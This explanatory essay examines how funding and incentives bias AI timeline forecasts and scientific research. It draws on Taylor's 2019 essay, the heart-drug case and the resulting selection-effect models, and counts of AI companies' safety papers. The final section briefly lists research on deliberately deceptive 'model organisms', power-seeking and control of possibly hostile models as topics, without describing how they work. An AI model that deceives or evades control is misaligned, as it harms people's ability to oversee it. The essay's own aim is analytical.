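These examples show that each pressure has existed, but not how often it distorts forecasts, because Taylor chose projects that failed. The Human Genome Project also promised a great deal by a fixed date and cost billions, and it finished early. The Marcus example is weaker still. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor whose reply to Marcus she had quoted, told her she had left out context. He was more sceptical about human-level AI than Marcus, who in his view liked to talk rosily about it arriving fairly soon. Another commenter thought Marcus had annoyed people mainly by claiming to have said it first. Taylor apologised to Lipton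 and linked to his reply. She also clarified that some of Marcus's critics were arguing against short timelines too, and that she was objecting to the effect of their rules for criticism.

### Why she did not stick to the technical arguments

Taylor expected readers to ask why she had written about credibility instead of assessing the technical case. She replied that nobody can assess that case in isolation, because social processes affect how accurate papers are and which ones a reader sees. The difficulty is the same as with unpublished drug trials, and it matters most to readers without expertise in AI.

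She added that the arrival date of human-level AI depends partly on what people choose to build and whether they succeed. In her experience, social pressure was also getting in the way of technical discussion. A well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, in case doing so sped up AI.

Taylor said she was not certain that human-level AI was more than 20 years away, and she did not deny that deep learning was a major advance or that it might change the world before then. She thought it possible, though unlikely, that some researchers had private evidence for short timelines. She did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying. She also said people with technical expertise should still judge technical arguments on their merits.

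Even so, she wrote that people were being "duped" into believing a lie. She said it had become a major one because 73% of technology executives in a survey expected human-level AI within ten years. She also said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for short timelines had merit, but she had little to add to what Marcus had said about them. Her conclusion therefore depended on a technical judgement that the essay did not defend.

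### Alexander's objections

Alexander objected to the words "scam" and "lie" because they suggest deliberate deception, while Taylor was mostly describing people who honestly report biased conclusions. He asked how she would feel if he called her a liar trying to scam her readers and then retreated to saying that she probably had some bias, like everyone else.

Taylor answered that she did not know how far Bernie Madoff was conscious of lying, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way. Another commenter added that Charles Ponzi had started with a plausible trading idea and may have been trying to convince himself that he could still repay his investors. Madoff is an awkward example because he pleaded guilty and said he had known that what he was doing was wrong. A long-range forecast is also harder for outsiders to check than a pyramid scheme. An auditor can find a pyramid scheme in the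 accounts without asking what its founder believed, but no comparable records existed in 2019 to show that a forecast for 2039 was false.

Alexander developed his complaint in a post, "Against Lie Inflation". He argued that if honest but biased statements count as lies, nearly everyone is a liar, and the word no longer distinguishes people who deceive on purpose. The strong language may also have hurt Taylor's case with some readers. One said that words like "scam" made them suspect the accuser was the one trying to fool them.

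Alexander's other main objection was that Taylor had listed the incentives on only one side. He imagined an essay that called the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertisements bias people towards it, without asking whether similar things bias people towards the Republicans. He thought she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or almost anything else. If so, her list has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. As a fairer test, he suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

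Taylor denied that she could have written an equally persuasive essay for the other side without lying. She said that lawyers can argue for anything, but judges still hear cases because some turn out stronger than others. She also thought that an essay on one party's marketing could be useful without a matching essay on the other's. This is a fair defence of writing the essay but a poor defence of its conclusion, because a judge hears both sides before deciding which case is stronger.

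Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, but said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor was criticising were professors. Businesses' errors would matter only to someone who had relied on their forecasts. Taylor replied that she had never argued that the truth must be the opposite of whatever businesses believe.

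He also worried that arguments like this turn tribal, with each side trying to show that the other's people are worse. Taylor said she did not know what it would mean for Marcus to be "bad", and that she was interested in what the replies to him revealed about attitudes in AI. But the essay has "scam" in its title, which makes it hard to separate those attitudes from the question of whether particular people are bad.

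### Pressure in both directions

Sarah Constantin, a writer who worked on practical uses of deep learning, argued that nonprofits and universities are no more neutral than businesses. She said they have even more reason to claim that a new technology is extremely dangerous, because they sell knowledge and gain when people seek their advice. "This has great opportunities and great risks, and you need guidance" is, in effect, an advertisement for a think tank. She added that AI might really have great opportunities and risks. Her argument is mainly about exaggerating how much AI matters, but it also bears on timelines, because a near danger makes a better advertisement than a distant one.

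Constantin was also less worried than Alexander about critics who go to the press. Alexander had suggested that members of a field may have reasons other than a conspiracy of silence for preferring to settle disagreements internally. She replied that people who tell newspapers that psychiatric drugs have side effects threaten psychiatrists' prestige, but do little harm to public knowledge as long as what they say is true.

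Other pressures favoured long timelines. One commenter said long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Many feared for the field's credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, especially those who had lived through the "AI winters", when funders abandoned AI after it failed to deliver on its promises. The commenter listed prominent researchers who had said human-level AI was far away, including Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

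Constantin gave a similar account. She thought that public opinion had moved from seeing deep learning as wonderful in every way to wanting to ban it, and that professionals were trying to manage this cycle because legitimate research would lose funding in a crash. Taylor accepted that people were also under pressure to hold mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines, and said that this could be studied alongside the pressures she had described. Nobody in the exchange measured which pressures were stronger, so readers could not tell whether to adjust the forecasts towards shorter or longer timelines.

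Caution can also look like bias. A commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking only for himself, pointed out that someone may sensibly plan for early AI while thinking it unlikely. Another cited Owen Cotton-Barratt's paper *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*, which argues that an extra year of work on AI's dangers does more good if AI comes early, because people will have had less time to work on them.

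For example, suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that human-level AI comes early, after the field has done 10 years of work, and an 80% chance that it comes late, after 100. An extra year of her work adds 10% to the field's total in the early case and 1% in the late one. If the benefit is proportional to that increase, the expected benefit is 2 (20% of 10) from preparing for the early case and 0.8 (80% of 1) from preparing for the late one. She should prepare for the early case, even though she thinks it is a quarter as likely. A critic who saw only her choice of project might wrongly conclude that she had short timelines, and then look for a motive behind them.

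Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. The commenter from the institute compared Taylor's challenge to an essay in which someone claims that biological weapons are too difficult for terrorists to make. An expert who knew the claim was wrong would not explain how to make them, so the essay would go unanswered. He added that a plan can reveal the facts behind it. The Soviet Union built its own space shuttle, he said, because the American one made so little economic sense that Soviet officials assumed it had a hidden purpose.

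Two remedies were proposed: people could publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning was private, or they could find someone both sides trusted. Neither happened with the organisation in Taylor's opening story, so outsiders had only its word, and it would have said the same things whether or not its secret reasons were good. Taylor was entitled to give its forecast little weight, but she had much less basis for calling it a lie.

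### What AI systems did next

Six years later, Constantin revisited her comment about the hype cycle and wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. She now thought AI's boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that people underrated it. She still thought some of them argued badly and were too quick to treat human thought as something machines could already do, and she allowed that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI) may have been the wrong word for what they were describing. The collapse in research funding she had expected in 2019 has not happened.

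Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, made a similar admission about people who had taken AI seriously in 2015. They shared a willingness to believe that AI would improve quickly and might matter enormously. But they disagreed with each other, and still do, so he did not conclude that he should have adopted their exact views. Neither he nor Constantin was endorsing a particular date for human-level AI.

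Language models have clearly improved. In 2019 the best-known one, GPT-2, could continue a text for a few paragraphs but often lost the thread. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but even with the full 20% reduction, GPT-5's figure would be about 49 times GPT-4's. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

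*the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes two criticisms of these measurements. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think it "misguided" to use METR's graph to predict what future AI will be able to do, and Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thinks it impossible to draw any meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. Witkin's criticism is a reason not to rely on the exact figures, but it is clear without METR's graph that systems which write and debug whole programs can do more than GPT-2 could.

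### The date is still unknown

Neither forecast of human-level AI has failed or come true yet, because Taylor's 20 years end in 2039 and the technology executives' ten years end in 2029. Recent estimates of when it will arrive fall on both sides of 2039.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
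| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts, and superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is demanding because AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation. Its dates also assume that AI meets this standard before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. On this definition, the typical expert still agrees with Taylor that human-level AI is unlikely within 20 years of 2019. Most Metaculus forecasters would disagree with her if she were using the site's definition of general AI. Based on recent test results, the institute has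 also said that its experts are probably underestimating progress.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, reports that the Metaculus community expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later and in 2033 by 2023. The site belongs to a campaign against building superhuman AI, which has an interest in showing that experts are too slow to worry and could have chosen a striking example. But anyone can look up the figures on Metaculus, and the estimate has changed little since 2023.

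Most volunteers on Metaculus do not raise money for AI projects, so funding cannot directly explain why their estimate fell by 16 years in two years. Taylor could reply that the volunteers read news and papers from people who do raise money. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to check whether the forecasts fell after new results that outsiders could test or after announcements that outsiders could not test.

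The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, is known for short timelines. In April 2025 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Later that year he said that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published it, and were now "a bit longer still" (Transformer, *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*, 2025). Some people ridiculed him for this. A forecaster who cared only about attention would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the admission is modest evidence that he was reporting what he believed.

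In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague named Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. To get from that rate to a date for human-level AI, forecasters still have to decide how long the tasks must be, how often a system must succeed, and whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary jobs. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that there is not enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

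### Was the analysis wrong, or just unhelpful?

Taylor was probably right that predictions of short timelines attract money and that fear of rivals encourages them. In the Fifth Generation case, some scientists privately said so. But she did not show that these pressures outweighed the ones towards long timelines. Her doubt about human-level AI by 2039 may still prove justified, and the progress since 2019 doesn't contradict her disclaimer that deep learning might change the world.

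Taylor's essay was still a poor guide to what was coming, even if everything she said about funding was true. A founder's stake in short timelines, like the charity director's stake in alarm, is a reason to give his forecast less weight, but it isn't evidence that human-level AI is far away. Readers would have needed evidence that deep learning was likely to stall to conclude that, and Taylor left it to Marcus to provide it.

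The boosters' success is not much reason to trust them either. Someone who predicts rapid progress every year, whatever the evidence, will be right whenever progress is rapid. Constantin's remark is a good reason to stop treating their incentives as proof that they were wrong. Finding out whether any of them had real insight in 2019 would require comparing their specific predictions with those of less enthusiastic people.

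Taylor's point that the date depends on what people do also counts against her conclusion. If predictions that human-level AI is near raise money, and the money pays for more researchers and computers, then exaggeration can make it arrive sooner. A reader who accepted Taylor's account of funding in 2019 therefore had a reason to expect faster progress in AI, even if he thought every founder was exaggerating. However, the Human Brain Project shows that money alone does not guarantee success.

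## How can funding steer a field when nobody is dishonest?

Taylor's critics objected most to words like "scam" and "lie", but one can study a field's funding without using them. If researchers already differ in their methods, a funder can change what the field concludes by choosing whom to support, even if every researcher honestly reports what she finds. This is a *selection effect*, a change in what a field produces that comes from choices about whom or what to fund, hire or publish, without anyone changing their mind.

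In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) described how funding steered research on a group of heart drugs, and built a model to check that this could happen even when every researcher is honest.

### The heart drugs

Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia. Cardiologists had drugs that suppressed arrhythmias, and many believed that these would also prevent heart attacks. Sensible Medicine explains that this belief was reasonable because observational studies had linked arrhythmias to higher death rates. But in 1989 a randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. Doctors had already prescribed them widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

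Cardiologists had disagreed for years about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed in 1979 that suppressing arrhythmias might save lives, but he also warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged them by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs and judged them by whether they suppressed the arrhythmia. This took days or weeks to find out, whereas a study of survival took years and cost far more.

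When drug companies wanted academic partners, they approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there argued that counting deaths would be unreasonably expensive. Researchers who disagreed attended, but none gave a talk on how to measure whether the drugs worked. Over the following years, the researchers the companies supported published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Their way of testing the drugs became the usual one, even among cardiologists who took no industry money.

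Holman and Bruner argue that the money did not change Morganroth's mind, since the methods he recommended in 1986 were much the same as those he had recommended in 1978, before he worked with industry. Winkle did change his mind after he found signs that the drugs could have deadly side effects. He began to test them more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Many industry-funded researchers later helped to lead the trial that revealed the danger, which would be odd if their main aim was to protect a sponsor.

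The history is more complicated than the theory. Companies that pick a conference's chair are lobbying as well as selecting. Other cardiologists could see what had happened to Winkle, and some may have looked less hard for side effects as a result. A clinician writing in the James Lind Library also blames publication bias. And since researchers could measure arrhythmias much faster than deaths, measuring arrhythmias might have become the usual test even without the companies' help.

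### How a minority method takes over

A funder can quickly change the balance of research in a field. Suppose two groups study the same drug, one with method A and the other with method B, and each publishes 32 studies a year. A company that likes method A pays for more of it, so that group's output grows by half each year, to 48, 72, 108, 162 and finally 243 studies, while the other group still publishes 32. By the fifth year, method A accounts for 243 of that year's 275 studies, or 88%, even though no researcher has changed methods.

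Suppose also that 75% of studies using method A find that the drug works, compared with 25% of studies using method B. Half of all studies favour the drug at the start, and 69% do five years later. A reader who only counts studies will become more confident in the drug, even though neither method's results have changed. If she sorts the studies by method, she will see that the rates are still 75% and 25%, and can ask which method is better.

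Holman and Bruner added beliefs and training to this picture. They adapted a computer model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In their version, 20 researchers choose between giving a heart drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher repeatedly tries the option she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the researchers she is in contact with.

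Their version has three new features:

- **Productivity:** Some researchers run more trials than others, between 50 and 100 a round at the start.
- **Method:** Researchers measure success differently, so each has her own success rate for each option, drawn at random from around the true one. If a researcher's method gives the drug 52% and no treatment 47%, she will honestly prefer the drug.
- **Turnover:** In each round there is a 2% chance that someone leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer has random opinions but learns her method from an existing researcher, and is more likely to learn it from a productive one. A researcher who runs 150 of the community's 1,500 trials has a 10% chance of being the teacher.

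The company then funds any researcher whose method overstates how well the drug works by more than a set margin. In one set of simulations the margin was 3 percentage points, so a researcher got money if her method gave the drug more than 48%. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round. It doesn't directly change what she believes or which option she tries, but her contacts see more of her data, and newcomers are more likely to learn her method.

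Even without the company, the community was less likely to settle on the better option when its methods varied more. Company funding reduced that likelihood further, and larger amounts reduced it more. If everyone used the same method, the company couldn't select researchers by method, so its money caused no such bias.

Holman and Bruner also added a public funder to their model, which supported every researcher who ran more than 75 trials a round. When the funder counted company-funded trials, the community became less accurate, because researchers with company money qualified more easily. Excluding those trials made the community considerably more accurate. A public body that rewards productivity can therefore amplify a company's preferences without sharing or even knowing about them.

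The simulations show that selection can mislead honest people, but not how often it does. The model leaves out any discussion of why different methods give different answers, whereas real researchers often argue about methods, as Lown's group did. The result also depends on productive researchers training more newcomers. That is plausible in most sciences, but the effect would be weaker in a field where students choose supervisors for reasons other than productivity.

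Scientists who work in industry often complain that they are distrusted for their affiliation. Holman and Bruner quote three who called this distrust "completely irrational", since they have the same education as academics and often the same mentors. They may well be as honest and skilled as anyone else. But the model shows that if a company chose them because their methods already suited it, an outsider still has a reason to ask what researchers with other methods found.

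### Accurate studies, misleading totals

A skewed agenda does not make any single result false. The early studies of the heart drugs correctly showed that the drugs suppressed arrhythmias, and repeating the experiments would have given the same answer. But cardiologists did not have enough studies that counted deaths.

Companies can get a similar result by choosing what to compare a drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials. In most of the industry-funded trials, the company had compared its drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial may be flawless, but a doctor cannot learn from it whether a competitor's drug works better.

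This differs from the problem of unpublished trials, which explain part of the link between sponsorship and favourable results. A company can publish a trial it has withheld, but full disclosure will not help if nobody ran the trial. A reader then has to notice for herself that the question was never studied. She can accept every published result and still think that together they provide too little evidence about whether the drug saves lives.

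### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Funders might also steer a field by paying scientists to work on something new. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how much this costs, using records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but sometimes sets aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

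Myers used an algorithm to measure how far a scientist would have to move from her earlier work to answer a call. It compares the text of her papers with the text of the call, and rates them as more similar when both often mention the same rare subjects. Of about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, only about one in 1,800 led to an application. Some scientists applied to calls far from their own work when more money was available, and Myers used such choices to estimate how much money makes up for a given amount of change.

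Myers found that scientists would change direction by one standard deviation only for a fourfold increase in their expected funding. In an early version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change "qualitatively small". His example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her next project could be anything from a similar trial of a dengue vaccine to a new way of tracking genetic changes in viruses, but she would remain a virologist in every case.

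Larger changes in research direction require more money. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for a general audience, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change her work by 30%, a change he often saw in the data. None of the NIH's common grants pays that much. He also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals, but both effects faded after four to five years.

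Part of this price may compensate scientists for working on unattractive topics rather than for the cost of changing direction, since NIH staff told Myers that they often use these calls to fill gaps in what they fund. Biomedical scientists also train for a long time, and a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. People in fields with cheaper tools might move for less.

A survey experiment suggests that the terms of a grant matter little too. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academic researchers hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked how each would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effects were small overall. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and their predictions may be inaccurate.

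These findings count against the cynical idea that scientists will study whatever pays. A modest grant is unlikely to turn an established biomedical scientist towards a topic she would otherwise have ignored. But the findings make it more plausible that funding steers a field through selection, because a funder gets far more for its money by supporting people who already do what it wants. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that the similarity of a scientist's work to a call affected her decision to apply much more than the size of the fund did. A funder that announces a topic will therefore mostly hear from people whose work was already close to it.

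Students have not yet specialised, so they should be cheaper to attract than established scientists. If a funder pays for doctoral places in one method, the field can shift towards that method within a generation without anyone switching to it. In Holman and Bruner's model, too, a company's influence lasts because newcomers learn from the people it funds.

### What companies choose to study

There is direct evidence that companies favour certain research questions. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched three databases for studies in any field of how companies influence what researchers investigate, and found 36. In 19 of these, companies tended to favour research on products, processes or activities that they could sell. In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Alice Fabbri said that medical companies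 tend to fund work on drugs and devices, which can bring in a lot of money, and that food companies typically study single nutrients instead of whole diets.

Companies may also prefer questions that direct blame away from their products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of the food industry's research projects were about lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and only 10% were about highly processed food. Lack of exercise does harm people, so those projects may be sound. But someone who read only industry research on obesity would read about lack of exercise four times as often as about processed food.

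Fabbri and colleagues concluded that corporate interests can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health. Their evidence is stronger on what companies fund than on what whole fields neglect. Drug companies can be expected to spend their own money on drugs, and if public funders respond by paying for work on diet and exercise, the field as a whole may be well balanced. The review also describes the existing studies without combining them into one estimate, so "19 of 36" is a count of papers and does not measure the size of the effect.

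According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, some studies have found that working with industry shifts academic agendas towards companies' needs, and others have found no significant change. The paper points out that this evidence comes from case studies, surveys and interviews, and that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own agendas. Interviews are particularly bad at detecting selection, since a scientist who got a grant because her topic suited the funder can truthfully say that nobody told her what to study.

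### Competition for credit

Rewards can also improve a field's choice of projects. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If every scientist works on whichever approach looks most promising, they may all choose the same one, and the field will have no alternative if that approach fails. Scientists who want credit have a reason to try something else, because they would have fewer rivals.

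Suppose ten laboratories want to work out the structure of a molecule. Method X has a 70% chance of working, and method Y has a 40% chance whether or not X works (these figures are invented). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that extra laboratories don't make either method more likely to work. If each laboratory picks the method that is more likely to succeed, all ten use X, and there is a 30% chance that nobody finds the structure. If one of them uses Y instead, that chance drops to 18% (30% of 60%).

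Now suppose that the laboratories care only about being first. If both methods work, each is equally likely to succeed first, and all the laboratories using the winning method have an equal chance of getting the credit. While all ten use X, each has a 7% chance. The first laboratory to switch to Y would have a 26% chance, made up of 12% for the case where only Y works and 14% for the case where both work and Y is faster. Laboratories will therefore switch until seven use X and three use Y, when none can improve its chances by changing methods. Because they compete for credit, the risk that both methods fail is 18%, compared with a 30% risk of failure if they all use X.

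A scientist who cared only that somebody found the structure would also switch to Y if she knew what the other nine were doing. Credit matters because few people are selfless enough to spend years on a method they expect to fail.

Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, used similar reasoning in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to defend the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, even when a second team is only a week behind. Society gains little from discovering the same thing twice, so Strevens argued that rewarding only the first success can divide scientists efficiently among approaches. The argument is weaker when a second success is also valuable. For example, patients benefit if another team independently confirms that a drug is safe, but that team has little reason to try if only the first result is rewarded.

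People who want credit may also cheat. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, an essay on LessWrong, raises this objection to Kitcher and suggests he could reply that fraud can ruin a career. That reply resembles Merton's explanation of why fraud is rare, and it holds only where other scientists are likely to check the work.

### When rewards crowd everyone together

The ten laboratories spread out because any of them could use method Y and get the full credit if it worked. A funder can remove that incentive. Suppose the credit is worth $1 million to a laboratory. While all ten use X, each can expect $70,000 on average, and one that moves to Y can expect $260,000. If a funder gives $200,000 to every laboratory that uses X, whether or not it finds anything, staying with X is worth $270,000, so nobody moves. The risk that everyone fails goes back up to 30%, even though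 the funder only wanted to support the better method.

Scientists also crowd together if they get credit before anyone knows which approach works. Hiring committees and grant reviewers have to judge unfinished research, and if most of them favour X, a young scientist who chooses Y may be out of a job before she can prove them wrong. An approach can also become easier as more people use it, because they share software, equipment and reviewers who understand the work, so crowding can attract people instead of putting them off.

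Even when credit spreads scientists across approaches, it may make them hurry. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, scientists who spend longer on a project do better work but are more likely to lose the race to publish. The projects with the most potential attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most and do them worst. In the survey by Myers and Tham, researchers cared less about speed when the hypothetical grant was longer or larger, which suggests that much of the racing in science is for money.

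Kitcher argued that a well-arranged community can make "good epistemic use of the grubbiest motives". Holman and Bruner describe their result as the reverse of his. They found that a badly arranged community can mislead itself even if all its members care only about the truth. The heart drugs fit both accounts. A cardiologist who counted deaths in the early 1980s could have become famous for showing that the drugs killed people. But she would have needed money for a study that took years, while colleagues who measured arrhythmias could publish within months and go back to the companies for more money.

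## Which incentives steer technical AI safety research?

Nobody knows yet which approaches to AI safety will work, so the field has no equivalent of the 1989 trial that showed cardiologists they had been relying on the wrong test. But anyone can count who publishes on which topics and ask whether the pattern suits the research's funders.

### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers that were on a company's website or whose first author worked there, provided the research could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. It assigns each paper to the topic it fits best and considers how work on each topic might affect a company's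 reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

| Topic | Papers | What a company might gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts skilled staff, but may encourage regulation |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, and more high-stakes customers |
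| Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Satisfies regulators, but a failed test looks bad |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Could make systems less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products, though some methods are far from ready |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little benefit for many years |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Bad publicity, regulation and legal liability |
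| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 | Useful, but nobody knows whom to blame for failures |
| Control of models that may be hostile | 0 | Little publicity value |

The first two topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. The clearest commercial benefit comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. Researchers first developed this method for safety, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer it to more speculative ideas in the same category, such as having two AI systems debate before a human judge.

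Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it, much as biologists study mice. A company that publishes such work may alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It also creates a record that the company knew about a danger, which could make the company look negligent in court. Yet Anthropic's own researchers pioneered this work, so such incentives do not always prevent companies from doing it.

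An account of incentives can easily fit any result, as interpretability research illustrates. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company might avoid the topic because progress would let governments require explanations of AI systems' decisions, or might pursue it to get ahead of competitors before such rules arrive. The second reason fits the 19 papers they found, but the first would have fitted equally well if they had found only two. An incentive that all three companies share also cannot explain why Anthropic wrote most of the papers (12 of 17 in the passage that makes this comparison, though the total is given as 19 elsewhere). Delaney and colleagues say that Anthropic's history and values may be the reason.

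A low paper count may not mean that companies neglect a research area. DeepMind had published work on interactions between AI systems, but the search missed it, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Companies may keep robustness research private because publishing it would help attackers. Research on AI control was also very new, and the only paper explicitly about it that Delaney and colleagues knew of had come out in December 2023.

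Their predictions would test the incentives better than the pattern they had already seen. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and removing dangerous knowledge, but saw no strong reason for growth in model organisms, safety by design or interactions between AI systems. Someone could now repeat the count for the two years since, using the same rules. Counting university papers too would help, because if universities also avoid a topic, it may simply be hard.

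### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, made such a comparison for more topics. They added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and compared the five with six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Universities contributed to 795 of these and companies to 383. For most comparisons, they divided each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

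By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI were about safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. In general, companies do not seem to publish less about safety than universities do, though they also have a commercial reason to study reliability.

Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about what happens after a company releases a product. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks such as misinformation, or to sensitive uses such as medicine. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The universities published more papers overall, so the table converts the counts into rates per 1,000 generative AI papers.

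| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 8 | 16 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Part of this fits a commercial explanation. Companies wrote about misinformation a third as often as universities did, but they wrote twice as often about errors, which annoy paying customers. The other rows fit less well. If fear of lawsuits kept companies from writing about copyright, universities should have written about it more than companies did, and they did not.

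Universities may neglect these subjects for a different reason, a lack of data. Only the companies can see how millions of people use their chatbots, and Strauss and colleagues want them to share those records with outside researchers. If universities then published much more about persuasion and addiction, that would suggest that lack of access had been the obstacle. If they did not, the subjects may be unfashionable, or too hard to study even with the data.

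The counts are rough. The search for medical papers used the words "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about a chatbot that gives patients bad advice. Only six company papers fall under flattery, persuasion and addiction, and a different list of keywords might easily have doubled the number. Companies may also study their products without publishing the results. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites a former OpenAI employee who said that the company's review process affects which projects people are willing to start.

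Strauss and colleagues blame companies' concentration on tests before release on commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with threats to human existence, but they did not measure either. An innocent explanation is that companies can still decide not to release a model at that stage. The wider literature may have similar gaps, since *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of safety research, found relatively little work on testing robots and other embodied AI systems in the real world.

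People who analyse researchers' incentives have interests too. Strauss and his colleagues belong to the AI Disclosures Project, and they conclude that companies should disclose more. Their counts can be repeated by others, so this interest is no reason to doubt them, but readers may want to be more careful with their account of the causes.

### Where the money comes from

A company's spending on safety is hard to separate neatly from its spending on products, because methods such as human feedback serve both. Grants from donors and governments are easier to count.

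Transformer put Coefficient Giving's grants to groups working on advanced AI at more than $205 million over roughly two years from January 2024. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about five times that amount in 2026 alone. The definitions may differ, but the donor's spending is clearly growing very fast, and so is its influence on which researchers can work full time.

Public funding is smaller and sometimes goes to different topics. Delaney and colleagues mention a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. This is a form of safety by design, one of the topics they expected companies to neglect. The AI Security Institute's alignment fund is less independent of the companies, since OpenAI provides part of the money. American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research,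 according to Transformer, so most American nonprofits in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI.

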